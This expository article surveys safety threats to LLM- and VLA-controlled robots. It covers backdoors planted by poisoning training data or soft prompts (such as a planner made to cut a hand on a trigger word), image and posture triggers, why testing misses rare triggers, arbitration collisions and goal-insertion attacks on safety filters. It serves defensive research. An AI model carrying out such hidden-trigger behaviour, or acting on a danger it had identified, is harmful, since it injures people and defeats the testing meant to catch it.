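*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of threats and defences, describes several alternatives. A system called SAFER runs a separate safety model alongside the planner and has another model score the finished plans. This can catch hazards that nobody wrote a rule for, but every extra model adds computation and delay, and models with similar training may overlook the same hazard. Other researchers calculate in advance which positions and speeds are safe, and their systems reject any plan that could take the robot outside those limits. This covers physical movement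 better than a list of places, but the calculation has to match the real robot, including whatever it is carrying.

### Measuring judgement and behaviour separately

Manufacturers need tests to compare these defences, and a good score depends on what the test requires a model to do. The ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), measures how well a model judges whether an instruction is desirable, given a description of a situation and sometimes an image. The researchers compare the model's answers with human opinion. They repeat the test with a constitution, a written set of rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, to see whether the rules improve the answers.

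Questioning a model this way helps find hazards that it fails to identify. A model that rates bleach as a suitable drink for a guest, for example, isn't safe to use for planning how drinks are served. But a model may not act on its correct answers. Some models in the RoboHarm test identified the danger and still carried out the request, which a benchmark that tests only a model's answers can't detect.

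RoboHarm does let the model act, but in a simulation with two robot arms, so it can't show whether a real humanoid would keep its balance or whether its controller would misread a command. A manufacturer could fill more of these gaps by giving the same instruction to the complete robot, with a dummy in place of a person, and recording the model's answer, the plan and the joint movements. The test should count a refusal as successful only if the robot also stayed in a safe position.

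## The knife demonstration and robot models trained on poisoned data

Even a test with a complete robot and a dummy can miss a dangerous movement if the robot makes it only in response to a rare cue. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden in a trained model until a chosen trigger appears. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data, which is called poisoning. At the robotics conference IROS 2026, researchers from Binghamton University presented a backdoor that made a robot attack a model of a human hand with a toy knife.

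### What the knife demonstration showed

Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, presents the demonstration as a warning about household humanoids and reports a success rate of nearly 100% "across various robot models". *MuTRAP* (2025), the research paper by Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, describes a narrower demonstration using a UR5e, an industrial arm, on a wheeled base rather than a humanoid. Someone asked the robot to serve an apple and added a made-up word to the request. Its planner, a language model, wrote a plan that began by putting the apple on a cutting board and ended by cutting the hand.

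The researchers don't state how many times they ran this on the physical robot. Their project page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, has videos of one harmful run and one normal run. These show that a real arm can carry out such a plan, but not how often it succeeds. The nearly 100% figure comes from tests of seven language models, in which no robot moved. The researchers counted how many of the harmful steps appeared in each written plan, and the averages ranged from 97.3% to 100%.

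Plans can earn partial credit on this score. If the harmful steps are finding a knife, grabbing it and cutting the hand, a plan with only the first two scores two thirds. An average of 97.3% could therefore mean that only 91.9% of the plans contained all three steps, which is still high.

Developers often adapt a large shared language model to a robot without changing the model itself. They use a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that the software adds to every request. The attacker leaves the model unaltered and corrupts the soft prompt, either by supplying its training data or by gaining access to the process that tunes it. Al Nahian and colleagues also assume that the attacker can access the model's architecture and weights during training. Later, the attacker must get the trigger word into a request, but needs no access to the robot's hardware.

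Without the trigger, the poisoned planners almost never wrote a harmful step. In a household simulator, five of them completed slightly more tasks on average than their clean counterparts, so their performance wouldn't have made anyone suspicious.

A plan checker such as RoboGuard might have caught this attack, because "cut hand" is easy to recognise in a written plan. Al Nahian and colleagues list RoboGuard among the possible defences but did not test it. RoboGuard would miss a backdoor in a VLA, because it checks only plans.

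### How a few examples can teach a hidden response

A VLA learns largely by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until its movements resemble the recorded ones. With poisoned data, training tries to reduce the total error

J(θ) = Σ_normal ℓ(θ) + Σ_altered ℓ(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the difference between the network's movement and the recorded one in a single example.

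Suppose 320 recordings show an arm picking up a brick, and three show it doing something else in the same situation. The network can't match both sets, so it mostly follows the 320. But if the three altered recordings contain a cue that appears nowhere else, the network can match both sets by picking up the brick when the cue is absent and making the other movement when it is present. Ordinary performance hardly changes, because ordinary requests don't contain the cue.

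The network may also learn to link the harmful plan to more words than the attacker intended. When Al Nahian and colleagues trained a planner on ten unoptimised trigger words, unrelated words in the same position set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With optimised triggers, this fell to 2.5%. A backdoor with unoptimised triggers is easier for a tester to find, but also more likely to hurt someone by accident.

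### Triggers in words, images and posture

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested a trigger word on a physical SO-101, an inexpensive desktop robot arm. Its task was to place a Lego brick on a square. They added three altered recordings to 320 normal training recordings. When the request contained the trigger word, the arm failed all 90 trials and moved to a fixed pose instead. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, as it had before the poisoning.

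A single altered recording cut success with the trigger word to 6.7%. But the same strange word reduced the unpoisoned model's success to 27.8%, so the poisoning accounts for only part of the drop. The backdoor disabled the robot and did not make it attack anyone. A humanoid that locked its joints in mid-stride might fall on somebody, but a test with a desktop arm can't show how likely that is.

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small mark in the camera image to make a simulated arm open its gripper and drop what it was holding. This worked in at least 98.67% of trials, even when they had altered only about one of the 432 recordings (0.31%). With equally few altered recordings, a trigger word worked in 31% of trials on average across three training runs. The wide spread between runs suggests that the word worked well in one and hardly at all in the other two.

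*FlowHijack* (2026), another paper on VLA backdoors, offers the explanation that these models often depend more on images than on words. The trigger can also be part of the scene, such as an open drawer, so the attacker doesn't have to change the user's request.

Image triggers are less reliable outside a simulator. On a physical Franka arm, Xu and colleagues used a blue cube as the trigger, and the attack worked in 20% of 200 trials. The cube stayed still, but its position in the image changed as the robot moved. In simulation, moving the mark to the centre of the image had cut the image-only backdoor's success rate to 0.5%. The physical test also used a different VLA, so the cube's changing position may not explain the whole difference.

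*BadVLA* (2025) reports similarly high rates for a coloured block, a mug and a stick, but only in simulation. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried that attack on a physical SO-101 arm, where it made 54.4% to 76.2% of the tasks fail, depending on the task and the model.

Guo and colleagues used the arm's starting posture as the trigger. They argue that joint angles are more dependable than images because lighting and camera position don't affect them. Across five models and five tasks on the physical arm, 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered trials failed. Some of these trials would have failed anyway, since the same poisoned models failed 2.9% to 21.4% of tasks without the trigger.

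Someone also has to put the arm into the trigger posture, and the researchers suggest a maintenance technician could do it. This would be harder with a humanoid, which often starts a task in whatever posture it ended the last one in. But for the same reason, a humanoid might reach the trigger posture by accident.

| Study | Trigger | Robot | Altered recordings | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
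| Bühler and Schutera | Word | Physical SO-101 arm | 3 added to 320 | Task failed in all 90 trials |
| Xu and colleagues | Mark in the image | Simulated arm | 0.31–5% | Object dropped in 98.67–99.83% of trials |
| Xu and colleagues | Blue cube | Physical Franka arm | 4% | Attack worked in 20% of 200 trials |
| *BadVLA* | Block, mug or stick | Simulated arm | Attacker controls the training | Average attack score of 96.1–98.3% |
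| Guo and colleagues | Starting posture | Physical SO-101 arm | 10% | Task failed in 89.5–98.3% of trials |

The triggers can't be ranked by these percentages because the experiments used different models, tasks and definitions of success. None of the experiments used a humanoid or made a robot strike a person.

### Why thousands of successful trials can miss a backdoor

Suppose a manufacturer runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no dangerous movement. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 0.1%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test.

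With a backdoor, the failure rate depends on how often the trigger appears:

f = qa + (1 − q)b

Here q is the share of trials that contain the trigger, a the failure rate with the trigger, and b the failure rate without it. Suppose the robot always fails with the trigger and never without it, and the trigger appears by chance once in a million trials. The chance of meeting it at least once in 3,000 trials is

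1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%

so the manufacturer would almost certainly miss it. A 95% chance of meeting the trigger would take about three million trials. At 30 seconds each, that is nearly three years of testing without a break.

After the sale, 10,000 robots that each perform 100 tasks a day would complete a million tasks daily. On average, one of those tasks would include the trigger by chance. An attacker who knows the trigger can raise q to 1 by showing the robot the right object.

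Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if they make the trials more unusual, for example by adding random words to requests. If unrelated words set off the backdoor 2.5% of the time, as in Al Nahian and colleagues' optimised version with ten triggers, 120 independent requests of this kind would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Random words wouldn't expose a backdoor triggered by an image or a posture. Testers must also recognise the failure as unusual, which is difficult with a robot like Bühler and Schutera's that fails half its tasks anyway.

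### Tracing the data and the weights

Data provenance is a record of who made each training example, which robot they used, and what anyone changed afterwards. A developer can use it to exclude unknown contributors. If one altered recording turns up, the developer can find everything else from the same person, remove it and retrain the model. But the developer can't tell from provenance whether a trusted contributor is honest.

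Someone also has to inspect the recordings. A community dataset for LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, contained about 22,900 recordings. Bühler and Schutera estimate that an attacker would need about 230 altered recordings to match the share in their experiment. A reviewer who watched 300 randomly chosen recordings would then have a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered recording. But if three altered recordings were still enough in a dataset of this size, the chance would be only 4%.

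Nobody knows which case better describes robots. Bühler and Schutera cite research in which 250 poisoned samples were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes, so the number an attacker needs may not grow with the dataset. The reviewer must also recognise an altered recording. An arm that stays still for 15 seconds is easy to notice, but Xu and colleagues mention another attack that makes the movement drift gradually, which would be much harder to see.

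A developer can publish a hash of the finished model's weights for each robot to check its copy against, and can also sign the weights. *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks*, a blog post by the security company VicOne, recommends checking the hash before every update and not relying on firmware signing alone. As with signed firmware, neither check catches poisoning that happened before release. Both have to cover every file that affects the robot's behaviour. In the knife demonstration, a check of the main language model would have found nothing wrong, because the backdoor was in the soft prompt.

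Guo and colleagues also propose a legitimate use for hidden triggers. The owner of a dataset could add one as a watermark, then put a suspect robot into the trigger posture to check whether its maker had used the data. This could help owners prove misuse, but it would also put backdoors in datasets from honest owners. A watermark that made the robot stop would be safer than one that made it move in the wrong direction.

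### Searching for triggers and repairing models

Trigger-search software looks for small changes to the input that consistently produce the same unusual output. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that several independent triggers should be harder to find, because existing methods mostly assume a single dominant one. This is plausible, but they left testing defences to future work.

The search can become very large if the trigger could be a posture. At ten angles per joint, a six-joint arm has a million possible postures, and the Unitree G1, with 43 joints, has 10⁴³. A search program can't try that many, so it has to follow clues in the model's behaviour, and finding no trigger doesn't prove there isn't one.

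Some defences try to disable a backdoor without finding the trigger. Guo and colleagues adapted three such defences from other kinds of models. Removing up to 10% of the network left the attack's success rate above 90%, and compressing the camera images reduced it only to 86%. The third defence, which directs the model's visual attention to meaningful parts of the scene, reduced the average success rate from 90.0% to 89.7%. The failure of the two image defences is unsurprising, because the trigger was in the joint angles.

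Retraining may not help either. In *BadVLA*'s simulations, the backdoor still worked after the researchers retrained the model on other tasks, with average scores above 90%. A company that downloads a poisoned model therefore can't assume that adapting it to its own robot will remove the backdoor.

Newer repair methods are more promising, though much of the evidence comes from models that describe images rather than control robots. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports cutting attack success to almost zero by removing suspicious parts of the image information while the model runs. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes resetting suspicious parts of a model to the values they had before the poisoned training. This requires a clean earlier version, which a developer may not have.

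*TMT* (2026) presents a detector for VLAs that runs while the robot works. In preliminary repair tests against three attacks, the repaired models still completed between 91.8% and 94.6% of ordinary tasks. The repair therefore preserved the robot's skills, but these figures don't measure whether it removed the backdoor. In one example on a physical robot, the trigger was an eggplant and the instruction was to put a carrot in a pot.

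*ATAAT* (2026), by Chen, Long and colleagues, presents a method for planting backdoors, although its full title describes a framework "against Backdoor Attacks". The method has a success rate above 80% when 5% of the data is poisoned. Defensive training would instead show the network possible triggers together with the correct movement. That could weaken the triggers a developer thought to include, but it offers no guarantee against others.

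Xu and colleagues suggest checking hazardous actions as they happen. For example, software could let the gripper open only when force measurements show that a surface is supporting the object. This could prevent a dangerous drop whatever the trigger, but the researchers have not tested it. Each hazardous action would also need its own rule.

### How much access an attacker needs

A common objection is that anyone who can alter a robot's training data or weights already has so much access that they don't need a backdoor. The objection is convincing when a manufacturer records all its own data and trains its own models. A malicious employee there could more easily install a violent movement and start it with a codeword, as DARKNAVY did with its punching G1. The posture attack is especially hard to carry out because it requires both altered data and someone to position the robot.

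The objection is much weaker for shared data. The LeRobot collection combined 481 datasets from many contributors, and a malicious contributor wouldn't have to break into anything. Bühler and Schutera's method reuses existing recordings, so the attacker wouldn't need a robot. Developers also use community data to train base models that others download and adapt, so a backdoor could reach companies that never saw the original data.

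The attacker still has to deliver the trigger. A trigger word has to get into the robot's instructions, perhaps through prompt injection, while a trigger object only has to be in view of the camera. A backdoor is also harder to find than an extra movement routine, because an engineer can read the routine's code but can't tell what a model will do by reading its millions of weights.

Poisoning a shared dataset gives the attacker little control over which robots the backdoor reaches or what it makes them do. The joint angles that park a desktop arm would put a humanoid in a different pose, and developers may filter the data or mix it with their own. Bühler and Schutera tested only one task on one type of robot, and they leave open whether a few altered recordings would have the same effect on other robots or in larger datasets. The risk is credible enough to justify a company tracing the source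 of every downloaded recording it uses to train a humanoid, but nobody has measured how likely such an attack is to injure someone.

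## Collisions caused by combining valid requests

Suppose a humanoid robot is walking towards a stationary person, and two of its planning programs each find a way past. One steers 0.5 metres to the left and the other 0.5 metres to the right. Either path avoids the person, but if the software averages the two, the robot walks straight into the person. This can happen when both planners work correctly and nobody has attacked the robot or poisoned its training data.

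When valid requests that arrive together cause a collision, the mistake is in the command arbitration, the rule that decides which command the robot follows. Valid requests that arrive one after the other can also cause a collision, because the first can leave the robot in a position where the second is no longer safe.

### Averaging, latest command and fixed priority

Giving one planner more weight than the other doesn't solve the problem. If w is the weight of the planner that steers left, the robot passes the person at a distance of

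y = 0.5w − 0.5(1 − w) = w − 0.5

metres to the left. With w = 0.7 this is only 0.2 metres, so the robot's shoulder would still hit them. If 0.5 metres is the smallest offset that clears the person, only w = 0 and w = 1 are safe, which means following one planner and ignoring the other. Averaging is safe only when every path between the two is also safe, for example when both planners pass on the left.

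*Behavior-based Navigation of Mobile Robot in Unknown Environments* (2017) describes a robot that combines commands by searching for a "good enough" trade-off between conflicting goals. This works for goals such as speed and smoothness, but if one command is to pass a person on the left and another is to pass on the right, a compromise can steer the robot straight into the person.

A designer can make blending safer by checking the blended command. In *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026), a car-like robot uses a learned weight to blend the commands of a route follower and a collision avoider. A separate monitor overrides the blend if the clearance is too small or the input is out of date. Such a monitor could catch the averaged path, which checking each planner's command separately would miss.

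Blending also helps hand over control smoothly. An outside program can take over the arms of a Unitree G1 by raising a weight from 0 to 1, and *unitree g1*, a guide for developers, recommends raising it gradually. This prevents a sudden jerk, but the arms still move through the positions in between, where they could hit a person's head.

Under the latest-command rule, each new command replaces the previous one. Unitree's *High-level motion service interface* describes an optional mode in which the G1 always follows the most recent speed command. If the two planners take turns, each sending ten commands a second, every command lasts 50 milliseconds. At a sideways speed of 0.4 metres per second, the robot moves two centimetres to the left, then two to the right, and walks into the person, much as it would if the software had averaged the commands. The rule also lets a planner's "walk" command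 cancel an operator's "stop" command that arrived a moment earlier.

Fixed priority avoids both problems by ranking the sources and following only the highest one that is still sending commands. An example configuration in ROS Index's *twist_mux_controller* gives manual control a priority of 100 and autonomous control 10. If the planner that steers right outranks the other, the robot passes on the right and ignores the command to go left. A field robot in *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020) also uses a ranking, but its path follower gives up control when the robot tilts too far, so that a program for correcting the tilt can take over.

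A priority rule needs a timeout, because otherwise a program that crashed could block every source below it. Until the timeout expires, the robot may continue with the last command, covering a distance of

x = v × t

where v is its speed and t the timeout. At one metre per second, the 0.2 seconds in the ROS example allow 20 centimetres. The G1's speed commands last one second by default, which allows a metre. AgiBot's *7.1 Motion Control Section* gives half a second for the navigation mode of the A2, another humanoid. A shorter timeout is safer near people, but the robot will also halt more often when the radio drops a few messages.

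An exception to a priority rule can let a lower-ranked command override a higher-ranked one. AgiBot's *5.1.3 MC Control Signal Configuration* ranks the remote control of its X2 humanoid at 80, the phone app at 60 and the planner at 40, each with a timeout of one second. But a command for zero speed doesn't restart the timer, so an operator who stops the robot by releasing the joystick loses priority one second after the last movement command. If the planner is still sending "walk", the published rules allow it to take over and start the robot again.

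The X2's stored motions, such as gestures, are exempt from the ranking. If a new motion is requested while another is running, the robot either rejects it or lets it interrupt, depending on a setting and regardless of which source sent it. The software for controlling a group of robots also overrides every other source while it is active, so the robot would ignore a stop button that a developer had added as an ordinary input source.

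Designers can prevent the unwanted restart with a lock. PAL Robotics' *twist_mux* describes a program that selects one command source by priority and timeout and accepts lock signals that block a source. If the operator's stop sets a lock on the planner, the robot stays still until somebody releases the lock.

### How one task can make the next one dangerous

Even a perfect priority rule can't prevent a collision between tasks that the robot does one after the other. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a humanoid interrupts one task to do another. In a hypothetical example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to a patient when a visitor asks it for a glass of water. The robot fetches the water, then resumes the delivery. The visitor is allowed to make the request, and each task is harmless by itself.

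The robot's state after the first task is different, though. Its state x includes its position, the angles of its joints and often their speeds. Let x₀ be the state before the interruption, A the original task, B the inserted one and x_B the state after B. Bao and colleagues call B a goal insertion attack if

Succ(x₀, A) = 1, Succ(x₀, B) = 1 and Succ(x_B, A) = 0

where Succ is 1 if the robot completes the task from that state and 0 if it fails. The robot can do either task from its starting position, but it can't do A after B.

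In one case, an obstacle is in front of a G1's chest. The robot moves its right hand from below the obstacle to a point on the left without touching anything. If another request first sends the hand to the right of the obstacle, the hand has to take a different path to the same point, and the arm strikes the obstacle.

Authentication and authorisation would not prevent this collision, because the requests are genuine and the users have permission to make them. A checker that examines each step separately could also approve both. Whether the collision happens depends on the arm's speed and posture at the start of the second movement, and a written plan may not include either.

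### What a safety filter calculates

The robots in the study also had a safety filter, which is software between the controller and the motors that alters movements predicted to break a safety limit. The filters and test tasks came from *SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit. One of its modules proposes movements without accounting for safety, and another adjusts them as little as possible to keep the robot clear of obstacles. The filter can therefore work with commands from a VLA, a human operator or a stored routine, provided they pass through it.

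The filter measures danger with a safety index, φ. Zero or less means that the robot is within its safety limit, and a positive value means that it has crossed it. The simplest index is

φ₀ = d_min − d

where d is the clearance between the robot and an obstacle, and d_min is the smallest clearance the designer allows. With d_min = 0.05 metres, this index becomes positive only when the robot is five centimetres away. But a robot that approaches at one metre per second and can slow down by at most 3 m/s² needs 1²/(2 × 3) ≈ 0.17 metres to stop. The designer therefore includes the speed:

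φ = d_min − d − 0.5d′

Here d′ is the rate at which the clearance changes, so it is negative while the robot approaches. The designer chooses the factor of 0.5 seconds. At one metre per second the index now reaches zero at 0.55 metres, which leaves room to brake. At 0.2 metres per second it reaches zero at 0.15 metres, so the filter doesn't interfere with slow work close to an object.

Let u_ref be the movement that the controller proposes. The filter chooses the movement u_safe that is as close as possible to u_ref, subject to two conditions:

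φ′ ≤ −D, and u_safe is within the limits of the motors.

The escape rate, D, is how fast the index has to fall. If D is too low, the robot may not stop in time, and if it is too high, the motors may not be able to make the correction.

### A correction that is too weak or impossible

Suppose a cupboard door hides a person from the robot until the clearance is 0.30 metres and the robot is approaching at one metre per second. The filter should have acted at 0.55 metres, but it first acts now, when the index is already 0.05 − 0.30 + 0.5 = 0.25.

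If the filter makes only the correction that the escape rate requires, the clearance follows

d′ + 0.5d″ = D

where d″ is the deceleration. Solving this for the starting speed of one metre per second gives

d′(t) = D − (1 + D)e⁻²ᵗ

and the robot stops approaching after using up

0.5 − 0.5D × ln(1 + 1/D)

metres of clearance. With D = 0.1 metres per second, that is about 0.38 metres. Only 0.30 are available, so the robot touches the person after about half a second, still moving at 0.3 metres per second. The index falls from 0.25 to 0.20 during that time, exactly as fast as the filter requires. The filter meets its own condition right up to the collision.

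With D = 1 m/s, the robot would need only about 0.15 metres. But at the start d′ is −1 m/s, so d″ must be 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 m/s². If the motors can produce only 3 m/s², no permitted movement satisfies the filter.

| Escape rate D | Deceleration needed at the start | Clearance used | Result if the limit is 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 2.2 m/s² | 0.38 m | Contact |
| 0.5 m/s | 3 m/s² | 0.23 m | Stops 0.07 m from the person |
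| 1 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.15 m if the motors could deliver it | No solution |

Bao and colleagues express the limit as a feasibility margin, γ:

γ = C − D − L

C is the fastest the motors can lower the index, and L is how fast the index would rise without them. In this example C is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and L is 1, so γ = 0.5 − D. A solution exists only if γ is at least zero, so the escape rate D can't exceed 0.5. Rates below about 0.25 end in contact, so the designer has to choose a rate between about 0.25 and 0.5.

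The usable range depends on the situation. If the filter had acted at 0.55 metres, even the weak correction with D = 0.1 would have stopped the robot 0.17 metres from the person. If the robot had approached at 1.2 metres per second and the filter had acted at 0.30 metres, no fixed escape rate would have worked, because the motors could have delivered at most 0.3 metres per second, which uses up 0.36 metres.

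Yet braking at the full 3 m/s² would have stopped that faster robot in 0.24 metres. The filter misses this option because it calculates only the next small movement and eases the braking as the robot slows down. Bao and colleagues identify this failure to calculate further ahead as a weakness of all the filters they tested. A correction can meet the filter's conditions now and still leave the robot in a state where no permitted movement avoids a collision.

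The calculation is harder for an arm because C depends on the arm's posture. In one of the paper's simulations, the part of the arm closest to the obstacle changed from the wrist to the elbow during the movement. The joints had less influence over the elbow, and the filter could no longer find a solution. Raising the escape rate prevented the collision, but above a certain value it made the task fail again.

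Several obstacles can also make the conditions contradict each other. If an arm reaches into a cupboard with four centimetres of space on each side and d_min is five centimetres, moving away from one wall brings it closer to the other. In *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, Chen, Sun and Liu (2025) found that protecting each limb separately often leaves no movement that satisfies every condition.

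### The seven filters

Bao and colleagues tested seven filters, which differ in how fast the index must fall and in what happens if the motors can't make it fall that fast.

| Filter | Condition on the index | If no movement satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) | Falls at a fixed rate when positive | No solution |
| Sublevel Safe Set (SSS) | Falls faster the larger it is | No solution |
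| Control Barrier Function (CBF) | As SSS, and may rise only slowly while negative | No solution |
| R-SSA, R-SSS and R-CBF | As the filter each is based on | Relaxes the condition, at a cost that the designer sets |
| Projected Safe Set Algorithm (p-SSA) | As SSA | Relaxes the condition as little as possible |

A CBF slows the robot before it reaches the limit. With the simple index φ₀ and a setting of 2 per second, it allows an approach speed of 2 × (d − d_min), which is 0.5 metres per second at a clearance of 0.30 metres and 0.2 metres per second at 0.15 metres. A low setting makes the robot cautious but slow, because the filter slows it even when there is plenty of space.

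If the condition is relaxed, the filter always finds a movement, as long as the motors allow one. In the example with D = 1, p-SSA would brake at the full 3 m/s² until the required correction became possible, and the robot would stop after about 0.17 metres. But relaxation can't help when the escape rate is too low. The R filters also balance safety against keeping to the proposed movement, so a badly chosen cost function can let the robot get too close.

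### Results in simulation and on a physical G1

In simulations with a single obstacle, Bao and colleagues found at least one harmful combination of tasks for every filter. In each case, the original task succeeded when run alone but failed after the inserted task had succeeded. They chose both the inserted task and the obstacle's position, so the result proves that such combinations exist, but not that one would arise in an ordinary room.

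The units in these results may be wrong. The paper gives the smallest distance between the robot and the obstacle during the original task as 0.0187 to 0.2729 centimetres, depending on the filter. If the centimetre figures are right, the robot missed the obstacle by less than three millimetres even without the extra request, and a slight disturbance might have caused the collision anyway. If the figures are meant to be in metres, the smallest distance was almost two centimetres.

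The next tests used scenarios already known to be vulnerable. Inserting randomly chosen tasks made the original task fail in 1,760 trials (35.2%), while the paper's automated tool, SIREN, found 3,277 failures (65.5%). The random result may matter more for everyday safety, because it suggests that a visitor could cause a failure by accident in a vulnerable situation. However, the totals can include cases where the robot only got stuck, and the paper doesn't say how many were collisions.

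A robot can't avoid the problem just by refusing requests near obstacles. When the random search for inserted tasks started near obstacles, 35.0% of trials ended in failure, almost the same rate as when it covered the whole space.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for this experiment. Its abstract gives SIREN three times as many attacks as the random method, but the text gives 1.86 times as many, which the totals support. The text also describes 35 scenarios, five for each of the seven filters, but the results list 40. At 125 trials per scenario, the reported percentages fit 40 scenarios. With 35, SIREN's success rate would be about 75%. Neither error changes the finding that every filter can fail, but the paper needs to explain where the other five scenarios came from.

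To test a physical G1, the researchers randomly selected one successful attack per filter from those that used only the upper body and a stationary obstacle. They report that the simulated failure recurred with all seven filters. In the SSA test they describe in detail, the robot completed the original movement without contact, but its arm hit the obstacle after the inserted movement. This is good evidence that the problem wasn't an artifact of the simulator, but the researchers don't give the number of repetitions, and the robot was neither walking nor near a moving person.

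Three of the researchers also helped develop SPARK, and two of them worked on p-SSA. They had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own filters, but an independent test would still be useful.

Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, simulated a G1 humanoid without inserted tasks and increased the number of obstacles. One of the five filters tested had collisions with five obstacles, and all five had collisions with 30. The number of time steps in contact with an obstacle rose from zero to 106 for CBF and from 166 to 294 for SSA. One long contact counts as many time steps.

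The safest filter also changed with the conditions. CBF had the fewest contact steps with 15 obstacles, but a different method did best with 30. Adding errors or delays to the measured distances changed the ranking again. Some runs repeatedly produced the message "No Solution", but Ghosh and colleagues did not count how often. Their preprint covers one task, and runs of up to several hours limited the number of repetitions. The results support the claim that a filter tuned for one situation may fail in another, but the researchers did not test whether a second user can cause the failure.

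### How likely such an attack is

Bao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the filter, all its settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's next task. An attacker could learn much of this by buying the same model and visiting the building, but would also have to know the robot's schedule and get their request accepted at the right time. Bao and colleagues also assume that the robot accepts inserted tasks, and they don't test how an attacker would insert one.

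The study also leaves out cameras and the software that estimates the robot's position. An error of a few centimetres could make a carefully chosen request harmless or a harmless one dangerous. The researchers can't estimate how common vulnerable situations are, and they say many scenarios contain no successful attack.

It is also unclear how many robots use these filters. The abstract refers to filters "shipped with humanoid robots", but according to the paper's ethics statement, manufacturers haven't yet included them in default configurations. For now, the findings are mainly a warning to companies that plan to rely on such a filter. A robot without one may be more likely to hit someone, because nothing corrects its movements.

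### Preventing dangerous combinations

Bao and colleagues' simplest proposal is to forbid new tasks from interrupting scheduled ones. An attacker would then have to guess what the robot will do later. The hospital visitor would have to wait for the water, which is acceptable, but staff would still need a way to send the robot aside in an emergency. The ban also doesn't prevent accidental combinations, since every task starts in the posture where the previous one ended.

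A robot could reduce this dependence by stopping and returning to a standard posture between tasks. If that takes three seconds, a robot that does 200 tasks a day loses ten minutes. The return movement could also hit something, so the software has to check it too.

The robot could also simulate the whole sequence before accepting a request. In the study, 125 trials took 61.1 minutes on average, or about 29 seconds each. That is too slow when someone is waiting for an answer, but it might be fast enough for planning a delivery round. A simulation would also miss a person who walks into the robot's path afterwards.

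Other researchers are developing filters that adjust their settings to the task and surroundings. This could let a filter handle more situations, but Sun and colleagues doubt that anyone can design one safe controller for every robot, task and environment. Bao and colleagues also suggest a monitor that halts the robot on contact. The monitor could limit an injury but not prevent the first impact, and an ordinary emergency stop might make the robot fall.

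They argue that a lasting solution requires a filter that looks ahead and proves that a safe movement will still be available at every later step. Such a filter would have made the robot approaching at 1.2 metres per second start full braking immediately. For a whole humanoid, the filter would have to predict the movements of dozens of joints and of the people nearby, fast enough to keep up with the control loop. Bao and colleagues describe this as an open research problem.

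## The South Korean packing-plant death and objectives that leave people out

The safety filters tested on the G1 had a minimum distance to keep from obstacles. A machine programmed only to complete a task may have no such rule. On 7 November 2023, a pick-and-place robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets killed a man at a packing plant in Goseong county, South Korea. Early reports claimed it had mistaken him for a box. The robot was not a humanoid, but a humanoid with the same job could make the same mistake and could also walk up to people.

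### What police said about the death

The man, who was in his forties, worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. Its arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries, according to an Associated Press report in The Star, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death at a vegetable packing* (2023).

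Police gave two explanations within two days. On 8 November they believed the sensor had mistaken the man for a box (Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*). The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) carries a similar account from the Yonhap news agency. On 9 November an unnamed police official said security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. He said the death was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The head of investigations at the local police station told reporters that the machine had no advanced AI (CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death as he checks whether it was* (2023)).

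The later explanation is better supported because it draws on video of the accident, though the official wasn't authorised to speak and the press reports don't include the video. If he was right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and the robot reached for it while a man was holding it.

The first explanation is nevertheless still repeated. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 599* lists the death as an AI incident on the grounds that the robot couldn't tell the man from a box. An April 2026 article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, *‘로봇 직원’ 때문에… 年 2.4명꼴 목숨 잃었다*, repeated the claim and misdated the accident to July 2023. None of these accounts gives the outcome of the investigation. In the first days, police thought human error more likely than a machine fault, but they were still checking for defects.

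A person who has to test a box sensor may well carry a box up to it, so "human error" explains little here. It is more useful to ask why the arm could move with dangerous force while the worker was within reach. 세계일보 explains that South Korean rules require a fence at least 1.8 metres high around an industrial robot, or a device such as a pressure-sensitive mat where a fence is impractical, but that no independent body has to check the installation. The reports don't mention whether this plant had a fence, or whether opening a gate would have stopped the robot.

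The test may have required the power to be on. For such work, ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, provides a manual mode that limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second and lets it move only while the person holds down a switch. It's unclear whether this robot had such a mode or whether the man was using it.

### Deaths during inspection and repair

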